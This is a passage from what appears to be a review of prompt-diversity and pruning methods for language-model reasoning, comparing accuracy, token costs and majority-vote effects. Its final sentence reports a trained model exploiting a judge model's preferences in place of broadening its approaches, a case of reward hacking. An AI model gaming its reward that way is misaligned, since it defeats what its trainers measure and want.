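| MATH, hardest level | One | 38 | 9,000 | 42 | 10,000 |
| MATH, hardest level | Two | 36 | 12,000 | 35 | 11,000 |

Pruning worked most clearly in the third row, where it cut token use by 87 per cent without reducing accuracy. Elsewhere it either reduced the number of problems solved or saved very few tokens. With reasoning off, it raised token use in one version of the block search from 438,000 to 1,038,000, because the novelty checks used more tokens than the pruning saved, and the search solved two fewer problems. The paper also includes breadth-first searches, but its full-tree results for blocks are identical to those for MATH in every figure, which is probably a copying error.

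The model was mainly detecting duplicates. In a separate test of the novelty check, the model was right 50 times out of 50 when most of the thoughts to prune were exact repeats, but at most once when none were. It therefore can't remove five versions of the same idea that differ in detail. An ordinary program could find exact duplicates in a puzzle like this without any model calls, and GPT-5 solved all the block problems it was given from a single prompt.

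### What the comparisons held equal

None of these comparisons held every cost equal. Among the methods that vary prompts, DIV-SE has the most complete cost accounting, because Naik and colleagues plotted accuracy against estimated cost in dollars.

| Method | Basis of comparison | Further cost |
|---|---|---|
| DIV-SE and IDIV-SE | Estimated price of answering the test questions | A one-time search for approaches |
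| Dipper | Same number of answers | 4,000 calls to try 200 prompts on 20 questions |
| GuidedSampling | Same number of solutions | Calls that list the ideas |
| STATe-of-Thoughts | Same number of responses | Choosing the actions |
| DoT, programming | Unequal budgets, with prices reported | None apparent |
| DoT, Game of 24 | Accuracy only | Unknown |
| Novelty-based pruning | Unequal budgets, with tokens reported | None apparent |

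A one-time search adds little compute per question if the program then answers thousands of similar questions, but it can take more compute than the answers if there are only a few. The program repeats the calls that list ideas for every question. With ten ideas and 100 solutions, these calls add about 10 per cent to the number of calls, but less to the number of tokens because a theorem's name is short.

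### When more diversity lowers accuracy

A different candidate is useful only if it has a reasonable chance of being right. In the earlier example of three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, removing a correlation of 0.5 raised the majority's accuracy from 60.8 to 64.8 per cent. But if the prompts that make the voters independent also reduce each one's accuracy to 55 per cent, the majority is right only 57.5 per cent of the time. Losing 3 percentage points of individual accuracy is enough to cancel the benefit of independence. Dipper's early losses on word sorting may be an example of this. Choosing prompts for accuracy alone did even worse there, which suggests that the available prompts suited the task badly.

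Weak candidates don't reduce coverage as long as one candidate is right, but they can win a majority vote. Suppose a program writes 20 solutions for each of five ideas, and only one idea works, producing 18 correct answers. If two of the other ideas each produce the same wrong answer 12 times, that answer wins the vote by 24 to 18. This probably explains part of the gap in the GuidedSampling results, where coverage rose by about 12 points but majority voting improved only from 32.8 to 35.9 per cent.

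Naik and colleagues also had a model read the answers from IDIV-SE and choose one, instead of counting votes. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on AQuA from 64.5 to 67.7 per cent but lowered GPT-4's from 79.9 to 79.2 per cent.

Lee and colleagues found that sets of candidates with distinct approaches gained more from extra computation when answering. Training a model to produce such sets is harder. When they rewarded a model for approaches that a judge model rated as different, it learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of broadening its approaches.
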